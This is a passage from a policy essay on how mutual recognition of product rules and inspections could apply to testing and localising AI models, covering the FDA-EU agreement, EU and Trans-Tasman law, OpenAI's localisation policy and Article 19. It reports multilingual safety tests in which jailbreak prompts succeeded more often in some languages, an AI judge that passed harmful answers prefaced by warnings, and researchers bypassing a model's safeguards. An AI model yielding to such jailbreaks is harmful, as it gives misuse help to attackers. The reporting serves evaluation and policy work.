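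The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28 EU countries, on 11 July 2019 (Belgian medicines agency FAMHP, *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, 2019). The FDA had taken five years to assess them all (Agence Europe, *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*). Companies still had to test batches of imported medicine until it finished (RAPS, *US-EU Agreement on GMP Inspections*), so even countries the FDA had already approved did not get the full benefit.

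Some evidence suggests that the annex saved work. Pink Sheet's *US FDA To Rely On Inspections From More European Countries* links to a report of a sharp fall in certain European inspections in 2017, which it attributes to the agreement. But the revised annex was in force for only the last two months of that year, so it may not explain the whole fall.

Recognition is also still partial. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists products the annex does not cover, including human blood, tissues and advanced therapies, and leaves human vaccines for later consideration. For human medicines from Slovakia, the FDA accepts only inspections of certain factories that make active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. Regulators can therefore recognize some of each other's work before they trust all of it.

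The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer groups, objected to the medical devices annex because it shifted public duties to private bodies abroad. It also warned that an agreement can tie the two sides' standards together and make them harder to improve. A country that tightened its AI tests might face the same difficulty if its partners were slow to follow.

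The history of these annexes suggests that, besides good measurements, a regulator needs the legal power to rely on foreign colleagues and a reason to want to. The FDA eventually had both. Its reason was that every inspection it could skip in Europe freed inspectors for factories elsewhere. OSHA, at least according to the EU, lacked both the legal power and a reason to use it.

### Cassis de Dijon

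The EU's own members go further and recognise one another's rules. The principle comes from a 1979 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The German retailer Rewe wanted to import it, but German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and Cassis had 15% to 20%. Germany argued, among other things, that weak drinks might get people used to alcohol. The court rejected these arguments, pointed out that a label could tell buyers the strength, and held that Germany needed a good reason to keep out a drink that was legal in France.

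*Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019) sets out how mutual recognition works for goods that EU-wide rules do not fully cover. A company can declare in writing that its product is lawfully on sale in one member state. Another state that wants to keep the product out must name the national rule and the public interest behind it, and show that its decision is proportionate. It can't refuse the product merely because the product achieves the rule's aim in a different way.

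The exceptions are broad. The EU treaty lets states restrict goods to protect public morality, public policy, public security, health, national treasures or intellectual property, and the court has accepted other reasons. Under the regulation, officials normally have to let a product stay on sale while they assess it. They can suspend sales at once if there is an urgent danger to health, safety or the environment, or if a general ban on such goods rests on public morality or public security.

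The principle has also worked less well than its reputation suggests. The EU's own evaluation of 2014 to 2016 found that mutual recognition "does not function as it should". *Increasing Legal Certainty without Trust* (Jan, 2020) calls it a failure and argues that businesses rarely rely on it. Jan cites these estimates, which the Commission collected for that evaluation and the reform that followed.

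| Cost to a business | Average per product and market |
|---|---|
| Adapting a product to national rules | €23,000 |
| Delay in entering a market | €115,000 |
| Giving up on a market | €136,000 |
| Challenging a refusal | €32,000 |

The businesses' answers varied widely, with adaptation costs ranging from €1,000 to €150,000, so the averages are rough, but they help explain why companies seldom insist on their rights. On these figures, a company facing a refusal would typically pay less to adapt its product than to challenge the decision. If it expected to earn €20,000 from the product in that country, neither option would be worth the cost.

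National authorities didn't follow the procedures well either. They had to notify the Commission when they restricted a product, and the Commission received 3,918 notifications between May 2009 and the evaluation. All came from six countries, and Portugal sent about 80% of them. Other countries surely refused some products too, so the total is a better guide to which authorities filed notifications than to how many products were refused.

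Jan expected the 2019 regulation to make the law clearer without solving the underlying problem, which is that national authorities do not trust one another. This was a forecast, because the regulation had applied for only three months when the article appeared. More recent figures are not encouraging. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, cites a 2025 European Investment Bank survey in which 62% of firms called the EU market fragmented for their main product, the same share as in 2024. The survey measures something broader, though, and the firms may also have had consumer protection rules and other obstacles in mind.

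### The Trans-Tasman arrangement

Australia and New Zealand also recognise each other's rules for selling goods. The New Zealand business ministry's *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement on goods* explains that goods need to meet only the sales requirements of the place where they are made or first imported. A stepladder that can legally be sold in Auckland can also be sold in Sydney without meeting Australian rules on its strength, packaging or labels.

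Australia's *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Act 1997*, the Australian half of the arrangement with New Zealand, keeps some local rules in force. Australian laws on how shops sell goods, and to whom, still apply if they treat local and imported goods alike. Australia could therefore admit a New Zealand product but bar children from buying it. The arrangement does not cover laws on taxes, customs or intellectual property.

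The act also has a long list of permanent exemptions. The national government and all six states exempt their laws on firearms, fireworks and indecent material, and all six states exempt their laws on gaming machines. Although Australia and New Zealand have similar legal systems, a common language and close ties, Australian states still decide which films and magazines their shops may sell instead of accepting the decisions of New Zealand's censors.

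Other exemptions, such as those for medicines, road vehicles, gas appliances and the prevention of plant and animal diseases, exist mostly for practical reasons. The list does show that governments wanted to keep decisions about indecency for themselves, even with a partner they trusted on almost everything else, though it does not prove that Australians and New Zealanders disagree about the subject. The EU treaty similarly lets states restrict goods for reasons of public morality.

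Many value requirements for AI concern the content that people see, so they resemble laws on indecent material more than rules for ladders. States would probably exempt them from any agreement to recognise one another's rules. Warning labels may not change that. A model could label a map as the Pakistani government's, just as Cassis bottles showed the drink's strength, but India bans publication of the map whether or not readers know its source.

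The act also allows temporary exemptions, which may suit AI better. An Australian jurisdiction can exempt goods or laws for up to 12 months to protect health, safety or the environment. Extending the exemption by up to 12 more months requires the support of at least two-thirds of the participating jurisdictions. A government can therefore act quickly, but it can't easily make an emergency measure permanent.

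### What world trade law requires

Most countries have no arrangement as close as these, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted some limits on their product rules. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires them to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose, for example because of the country's climate, geography or technology.

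A government's rules also must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. The agreement lists national security, the prevention of deception, and the protection of health, safety and the environment as examples, so a government could argue that protecting its culture or public morals should also count. The agreement would then limit how the government pursued that aim, but would not determine which values it should hold.

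The agreement's notification duty may be more useful. A government must notify other members of a planned rule that could significantly affect trade if the rule departs from the international standard or no such standard exists. It must do this while it can still change the draft, allow time for comments, and take them into account. A developer that learned of a value requirement at this stage could point out that it conflicted with another country's law. In an emergency, the government can adopt the rule first and notify the others afterwards.

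But the agreement covers goods, not services. A rule about an assistant built into a phone or toy could plausibly fall under it. A hosted chatbot looks much more like a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify software that people download. The WTO's separate agreement on services lets states take measures necessary to protect public morals or public order. It requires them to report certain new laws, but not while they are drafts. The trade rules that give the best early warning of new laws therefore probably do not cover the chatbots that most people use.

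### Recognition under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for recognition of foreign tests. Under Article 39 (European Commission version consolidated to 27 July 2026), the EU can authorise test bodies from a country with which it has concluded an agreement. These bodies can then do the work of the EU's own *notified bodies*, which assess certain high-risk AI systems, provided they meet the same requirements as European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

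Recital 127 of the EU AI Act refers to the EU's commitments under the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade and asks the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. Such an agreement has to cover AI assessments. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States would not help an American laboratory as it stands, because none of its six annexes deals with AI.

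Even with an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul or Toronto would test a system against European requirements, not Korean or Canadian ones. Article 39 of the EU AI Act could spare a developer a second assessment of certain face-recognition systems. It would not settle which map of Kashmir a chatbot should draw, and it does little for other disputes over what chatbots may say, because the act's requirements for high-risk systems concern matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

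### Joint testing by national AI institutes

Before governments can rely on foreign AI tests, they need to know whether different testers get the same results. National AI safety and security institutes have begun to check this. In their first joint exercise, run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. They cared more about the testing process than the scores. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, concluded in a summary that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes needed to make their methods more consistent.

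The next exercise dealt with safety. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes its aim as developing a better, shared way to test models across many languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None came from China or the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models.

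The institutes took about 700 English prompts and translated them, in whole or in part, into nine other languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered them. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people checked its judgments.

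Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Rates in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with at least one of the models giving acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

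These models are old, and the scores come from a single run in each language, often with few people checking the answers, so the exercise is more useful for learning about testing than about today's models. The AI judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The judge often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. A country that accepted foreign test results based on this judge would also be accepting its errors, which would be worse for some languages than for others.

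Some prompts were also harmless under one country's law but not another's. The Canadian team evaluated the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt meant to catch copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless there. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is still protected. The London laboratory could therefore fail an answer reproducing the poem even if the Toronto laboratory had passed the same answer.

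A shared pass mark can also hide differences in outlook. When a user asked about denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only mildly. Both passed because neither broke the safety criteria. A government that wanted a firmer or milder answer could not tell from the passes which one it was getting.

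### Which results countries could share now

Tests of security and dangerous capabilities are the best candidates for mutual recognition. Whether a trick can make a model reveal a password does not depend on a country's history or religion. Almost every government also wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. An institute that trusted another's work could accept such results and do other work instead of repeating the tests, much as the FDA relies on European regulators' inspections of drug factories.

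Testers would have to state which languages they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken when people mix languages or write in languages other than English, particularly those with little training data. Kenya could accept a British test of a model's resistance to misuse in English, but would still need one in Kiswahili. It would also have to check that the British institute had tested the system Kenyans use, with the same prompts and filters.

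Recognising institutes in advance would help countries keep up with AI development. The FDA took five years to assess 28 countries' regulators, by which time any AI model would be out of use. But because the FDA assessed the inspectors rather than a particular drug, one assessment covers their inspections of many factories. Countries could likewise assess one another's AI institutes once, recheck them from time to time, and accept their reports on each new model.

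Tests of values need a different arrangement, in which countries share the method and the record of answers but each sets its own pass mark. Suppose a laboratory asks a model for a map of Kashmir 100 times, and the model draws dashed lines 55 times, gives India's official map 25 times and Pakistan's 12 times, and supplies no map the other 8 times. If India's and Pakistan's map laws cover chatbots, 33 of the answers are legal in India and 20 in Pakistan. All 100 are legal in Norway, which has no such law. The three countries can use the same test results without accepting one another's views of the border.

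This works because the laboratory only has to report which map appeared. Judging whether an answer about a famine harms the national image is harder. In BabelSafe, raters agreed with the labels less often on a model's answers than on plain requests, even though they had a written rule. A shared test could avoid some of this trouble by recording features that outsiders can check, such as whether the answer gives a death toll or names the officials responsible. Each country would then decide which features to require or forbid.

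## A common core with limited national choices for AI models

An arrangement based on the Eurocodes would fix most of a model's behaviour for every country and leave a short, published list of points for each state to decide. No AI developer appears to have fully built one. OpenAI has come closest, with the localisation policy it published on 6 February 2026 and the parts of its Model Spec that the policy relies on.

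### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI applies its "red-line principles" to every deployment of its models, including those it builds with governments under its OpenAI for Countries programme. It promises not to allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. It also rules out manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, and uses that erode people's participation in civic life, and it promises to protect users' privacy.

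OpenAI makes further promises only for the products it offers directly to consumers, chiefly ChatGPT. Besides keeping the substance and balance of facts the same and disclosing what it omits for legal reasons, it promises to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to identify anything it adds.

Omitting facts changes the balance of an answer even when readers are notified of the omission. If a model leaves out one army's casualties, readers who see the notice still do not have the figure.

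The wording is also unclear about laws that require a false statement. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI bars localisation from overriding anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". One purpose of the root rules, the highest level, is to avoid violations of law. Truthfulness and objectivity are only user-level defaults, as OpenAI explained in March 2026. A government could therefore argue that OpenAI should add an official falsehood and label it as an addition. OpenAI probably does not intend this, since it also promises not to change the substance of the facts, but it has not said whether that promise or legal compliance would prevail.

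According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec left the red lines unchanged, but OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and less on physical harm when it explains what root rules should prevent. It is hard to determine which laws are applicable to a model with users in almost every country. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also added defaults on following relevant social norms, which may give the model more room to adapt to local manners.

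Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published promises comparable to OpenAI's about what a country may change. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, which Mowshowitz says emphasises character and virtue over rules of action, unlike the Model Spec. The constitution explains how Claude should weigh the wishes of Anthropic, business customers and users, but it is not a localisation policy.

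### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported a case that tests it. According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

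Unnamed sources gave most of the details. They expected the new version to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government to use, but Albergotti does not attribute the claim about the political line to them.

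The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when it did so. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might be told that the request violates local law. OpenAI would then have kept its promise of transparency without answering the user's question.

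The government version is harder for outsiders to inspect. Albergotti reports that OpenAI makes such versions through post-training, so nobody can read the changes as they could read a system prompt. OpenAI also has a financial tie to the customer's side through MGX, an investment company backed by G42, which invested in OpenAI in October 2025. An outside reviewer would want to know about this investment, though it does not show that the money influenced the model.

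Later news has mostly concerned administrative work. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). In the first pilot, AI helps with regulatory checks on food imports, and officials make the final decision on each application. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) also focuses on administrative work. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that the partnership began early in the year. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it finished the version Semafor described, or how that version answers political questions.

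#### Which promises cover a government's version

For business customers and organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, the consumer promises are only recommendations. A version that only officials use would probably fall into one of these categories.

| Promise | Public ChatGPT in the UAE | Version for Emirati officials |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Binding | Binding |
| Access to safety-critical information | Promised | Encouraged |
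| Same substance and balance of facts | Promised, apart from legal omissions | Encouraged |
| Notice of omissions and additions | Promised | Encouraged |

A business customer's explicit instructions can also override the default of objectivity. Following an instruction to present Emirati foreign policy favourably would therefore break no binding promise, unless OpenAI judged that doing so was manipulation or crossed another red line.

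OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving its customers so much freedom. Users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, and a customer that imposes overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. Both reasons are weaker when the customer is a government rather than a business. An official may have to use whatever tool the ministry chooses, and someone who needs an import permit cannot apply to another government for it.

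The gap would matter much more if a government offered its version in schools or through a public website. People who had never chosen that version would get its answers, and OpenAI's published promises would not guarantee that they were told what was missing.

### The Estonian pilot

Estonia is an easier case because the pilot of ChatGPT for students there adds material to the shared model without requiring the model to hide anything. According to OpenAI, the pilot draws on local approaches to teaching as well as the curriculum. If the assistant teaches fractions in the order that Estonian schools prefer, students in Finland lose nothing, and no other country is likely to have a law against it.

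The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so the promises about balance and notices are probably optional there too. This would matter if a school system wanted a particular account of a disputed event. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which Russian officials dispute. The historical evidence supports the Estonian account, so a model that gave the same facts everywhere could teach it in Estonia without a national layer, though it might need one to satisfy Russian officials.

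### Who writes, checks and judges

Like the older systems, OpenAI's policy has a core and some room for national variation, but one company fills most of the roles that those systems divide among several bodies.

| Role | IEC and CENELEC | Eurocodes | Mutual recognition in the EU | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the core | Committees of national experts | CEN's committees | The EU sets the principle; states write their own product rules | OpenAI's staff |
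| Opening a point to national choice | A country declares a difference; CENELEC requires a conflicting law | The drafters, in a note in the text | EU law lists grounds for exceptions | OpenAI |
| Publishing deviations | IECEE's list, with details for members; CENELEC's annexes | National annexes | States notify the Commission | Notices in consumer answers, but no apparent register by country |
| Checking | Certification bodies and laboratories | National building authorities | Authorities where the product is on sale | OpenAI; outsiders can test public models |
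| Hearing disputes | CENELEC's committees and Technical Board | National authorities and courts | National courts and the EU Court of Justice | No outside body |

OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec and that people from several departments approve the final text. It also collects outside views. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which OpenAI acknowledged did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

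OpenAI has made some outside checking possible. In 2025 it placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone may copy or adapt it, and released a set of test prompts. In 2026 it added Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. A university could run these tests on the public ChatGPT in Dubai and in Dublin and compare the answers, but it could not test a version that only Emirati officials can access.

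OpenAI's overlapping roles create a conflict of interest. A government that asks the company for an exception may also be a large customer, and OpenAI can grant the exception, test its own work and decide whether a complaint has merit. By contrast, the CENELEC committee that examines a country's request for an exception has nothing to sell to that country.

It can also rewrite the core at short notice. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, according to its release notes and Releasebot. Some of this speed is useful, but a promise that a government or user relied on could change within months.

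A company such as OpenAI can refuse a demand and, if necessary, leave the country, whereas CENELEC's committees may not challenge the national law behind an A-deviation.

### An illustrative national annex

The following annex shows how a state's choices for a model might look. The country is invented, and no developer or government has adopted the document. The annex assumes that the common core lists in advance the points each country may decide and the options it has.

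| Entry | Type | Rule in the core | The country's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | Local fact | Give the number for the user's location | 112 |
| Age at which safeguards for teenagers end | Parameter | Default 18, permitted range 18 to 21 | 19 |
| Emblem of a banned organisation | Omission with notice | Omit only what a published law prohibits, and tell the user | No pictures of the emblem; descriptions in words remain |
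| Denial of a massacre | Outside the permitted choices | Give the same documented facts everywhere | Request refused |

#### Emergency number

Testers would use each of the country's languages to ask for the emergency number, both directly and through messages such as "my father has collapsed". They would then repeat the questions as a resident on holiday abroad, who needs the number for the place where the emergency is happening. Each question has a right answer, so the pass mark can be 100%.

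The annex would give the number, its official source and the date it was last checked. If the country changed its number, the developer could update the entry the same day without waiting for a new edition of the core.

#### Age limit

The Under-18 Principles that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in December 2025 suggest what the safeguards might be for users aged 13 to 17. The model should refuse sexualised or violent role-play, refuse to help conceal harm, and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when credible risks arise.

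In the illustration, countries may raise the age but not lower it, so none can remove the safeguards from children. EU data protection law has a similar setting, but it lets countries lower the age instead. Children can normally consent to an online service's use of their data at 16, and a member state may lower that age to no less than 13. OpenAI's system level would be a natural place for such a setting, because it already lets the company vary rules by characteristics such as age.

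Testers could run the same 300 prompts on accounts of people aged 18 and 19. Inside the country, the safeguards should apply only to the 18-year-olds. In a country that kept the default, they should apply to neither group. If the model estimates ages from conversations, testers would also have to count how often it mistakes adults for teenagers and vice versa. The annex would state the default, the chosen age, the reason for the change and both error rates.

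#### Banned symbol

Germany, for example, bans the public use of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching, research and art. In the illustration, a user who asked for a picture of the emblem would instead get a written description of it, the organisation's history, and a sentence explaining that national law prohibits the picture.

This entry needs more tests than the others:

- requests for the picture from inside the country, to measure compliance
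- permitted questions about the organisation's history, to measure over-refusal
- requests for the picture from countries without the ban, to measure leakage
- a check that each omission comes with a notice that cites the correct law

Exceptions for teaching would be hard to apply, because a chat model cannot verify that someone is a teacher. The annex would have to state how the model handles them, for example by allowing the picture in an answer that is clearly a history lesson. It would also give the name and date of the law, the text of the notice, the test results and a date for review. A model's entries would need checking at least once a year and after every major update.

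#### A demand to deny a documented event

Suppose the government also wants the model to deny that a massacre took place, even though an international court has established that it did. No entry in the core allows this, so the developer would refuse. It would also publish the demand and its reason for refusing, if the law allowed.

Testers would ask about the massacre from inside and outside the country and compare specific facts in the answers, such as the date, the approximate death toll and the people the court found responsible. The answers could differ in tone but not in those facts. If the government insisted that the model deny the massacre, the developer would have to break the law or withdraw. The annex cannot prevent that conflict, but everyone would know about it before the model went on sale.

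The government might instead pass a law against any mention of the massacre. The resulting entry would look much like the one for the emblem, with a published law, an omission and a notice. OpenAI's current policy would probably allow the omission, even though users would learn nothing about what had happened. The core therefore needs a way to tell acceptable prohibitions from unacceptable ones.

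### Article 19 as a test for omissions

International law already combines a common core with limited national choices. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, has more than 170 member states. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction is provided by law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary.

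*Legality* requires a law that sets out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids. Vietnam's undefined "cultural values" would probably fail this test, and an official's private request to a developer certainly would.

The *legitimate aims* form a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Protecting the national image is not among them, although a government might try to present it as a matter of public order.

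*Necessity* means that the restriction serves its aim, is proportionate to it and goes no further than it must. India's map act is fairly precise, and the government could cite national security, but it is more doubtful that the act is necessary. Requiring a label that names the government whose position each map shows would restrict people less than imprisoning them for publishing the wrong map.

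The ban on the emblem could pass the test because it is specific, may protect people the organisation once attacked, and still lets models describe the history in words. The ban on mentioning the massacre would almost certainly fail. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, stated in General Comment 34 (2011) that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty. A core that used the test could let models omit the emblem but not the massacre, even if both laws were clear.

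Some cases are harder. In 1996 the same committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers for extermination, because such statements could strengthen antisemitism. A ban on denying an atrocity and a ban on discussing one both restrict speech about history. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to examine each law's purpose and effect, which takes more judgment than running a bank of questions.

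Article 19 binds states, not companies, but the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) call on companies to respect human rights. The Oversight Board already applies the Article 19 test to Meta's content decisions, so developers would not have to invent a procedure. Governments that have not accepted the treaty would be harder to persuade. The UAE has not joined it, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

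The test also suits prohibitions better than requirements to add content. It was written for governments that silence people, but a model required to add an official statement may still be free to say everything else. A common core would need a separate rule for these additions, such as requiring the model to attribute them to the government and not state them as fact.

### Who could set the core

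A company can write the common core quickly and knows what its models can do, but nobody outside the company chose its staff for the task. An intergovernmental body would have more formal authority, but it would let governments decide how far a model may contradict them, and many would want strict limits. Standards bodies such as ISO and the IEC have experience with drafting and appeals, but companies employ many of the experts who serve on their committees. A panel of ordinary people from many countries could represent users better, though someone would still have to choose the members and turn their views into rules.

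These roles could be divided among several bodies. A committee of governments, developers and independent experts could write the core and list the points open to national choice, after consulting a citizens' panel on the most disputed ones. Independent laboratories could test the national layers, and a separate panel could hear complaints and publish its decisions. The developer would still build the model and could refuse to serve a country. This division would remove the worst conflict of interest without making the developer wait years for every change, provided the committee specified only outcomes and left the engineering to the developer.

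A more basic objection is that any core carries somebody's values. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying that deciding what counts as helpful and safe is "inherently value-laden" and that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. A core that favours open debate reflects a view about how people should form their beliefs. It decides part of the question against someone who thinks a community should protect its members from blasphemy, before the national annex applies. The objection also applies to Article 19, because many of today's states were still colonies when work on the treaty started.

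One reply is that people can accept the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. A Muslim, a Buddhist and an atheist may all agree that a model should not help to plan a massacre, even if they disagree about why killing is wrong. This is a good defence of the red lines, but it is much weaker for rules about blasphemy or sexuality, where people disagree about the rules themselves.

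Another option is to keep the core small. It could cover severe harms, documented facts and notices that a model has left something out, and leave manners, tone and moral advice to each country. Fewer people would have reason to object, but the core would protect less. A core this small would stop the Emirati government from making a model deny a documented event, but not from making it praise the monarchy's policies.

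Defenders of a core can also point out that a national layer reflects somebody's values too. Even a layer based on a faithful survey, like PLURAL's adapters, leaves minorities with an outlook they don't share. This reply shows only that removing the core would not make the model neutral, not that the core's values are better.

Defining a documented event may be the hardest drafting problem. A strict definition could require a final judgment by an international court. It would cover the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, because both the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the International Court of Justice have ruled on it. It would exclude the killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915, which most genocide scholars regard as genocide but no international court has ruled on. Turkey, which rejects the term "genocide", could then ask for a different description. A looser definition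 based on agreement among historians would cover both events, but the drafters would have to decide which historians count.

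## The case for interoperability and the case for sovereignty

Some governments will say that the decision was theirs to make, whoever writes a common core. OpenAI's GPT-4 told users that Japan and South Korea dispute who owns Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls. The answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and prompted Korean efforts to build national models, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues recount in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

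Japan claims the islets, so GPT-4's answer was accurate. Supporters of interoperability, who want one model to serve many countries, can argue that everyone should get that answer. Supporters of sovereignty can reply that an American company has no right to tell Koreans that their territory is in doubt.

### Who may govern what a model says

Sovereignty is easiest to defend in a democracy. Voters already decide, through parliaments and courts, what broadcasters may air and what state schools teach. An assistant that millions of people consult every day could influence them as much as broadcasters or schools do. If Korean voters have no say over how an OpenAI assistant answers, for example, OpenAI staff they did not elect decide instead.

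Yew and colleagues connect this argument to the older idea of "Westphalian" sovereignty, which means excluding outsiders from authority within a territory. For AI, that includes protecting a country's language and culture from domination by foreign models. Former colonies have particular reason to worry, because European empires suppressed local languages and knowledge.

A state can regulate a developer without punishing any user, because the developer, unlike a telephone company, composes half of each conversation, and does so for millions of people at once. One objection is that a chat is private, more like a telephone call than a broadcast, and few people want the state to police their calls. This concern remains even if the state regulates only the developer, because a guardrail that enforces the rule has to read what people type.

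### Whose outlook the default answers express

Supporters of sovereignty also argue that a shared model already reflects the outlook of a few places. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, part of the Community Alignment project led by researchers at Meta. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

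Each person read 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short answers. Three of the answers expressed different values, and the fourth was what Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote by default. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions:

- from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones
- from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses autonomy and tolerance

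The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that favoured secular values and self-expression, while people's choices were spread widely across both dimensions. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Their answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

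The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The researchers left out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which people often did. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
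| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Choosing at random would give 25%, so the default was fairly popular everywhere, which supports the case for a shared model. Critics of a shared model can point out that the default was far less popular in India than in the United States. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

Findings differ on how much the language of the prompt matters. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of the country that developed it. It also found that changing the prompt's language generally made no significant difference, unlike the Hindi result. The results may differ because one study used debating statements and the other used everyday requests.

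A developer could respond by training the shared model on the preferences of more people, so that it reflects a wider range of views without any national layers. This would probably help, but the developer would still decide whose preferences to collect and how to weigh them.

### The access restrictions of June 2026

Dependence on foreign suppliers became a practical problem in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no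 specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. An official told Axios that the administration had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

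Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

OpenAI accepted a milder restriction on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users and partners around the world.

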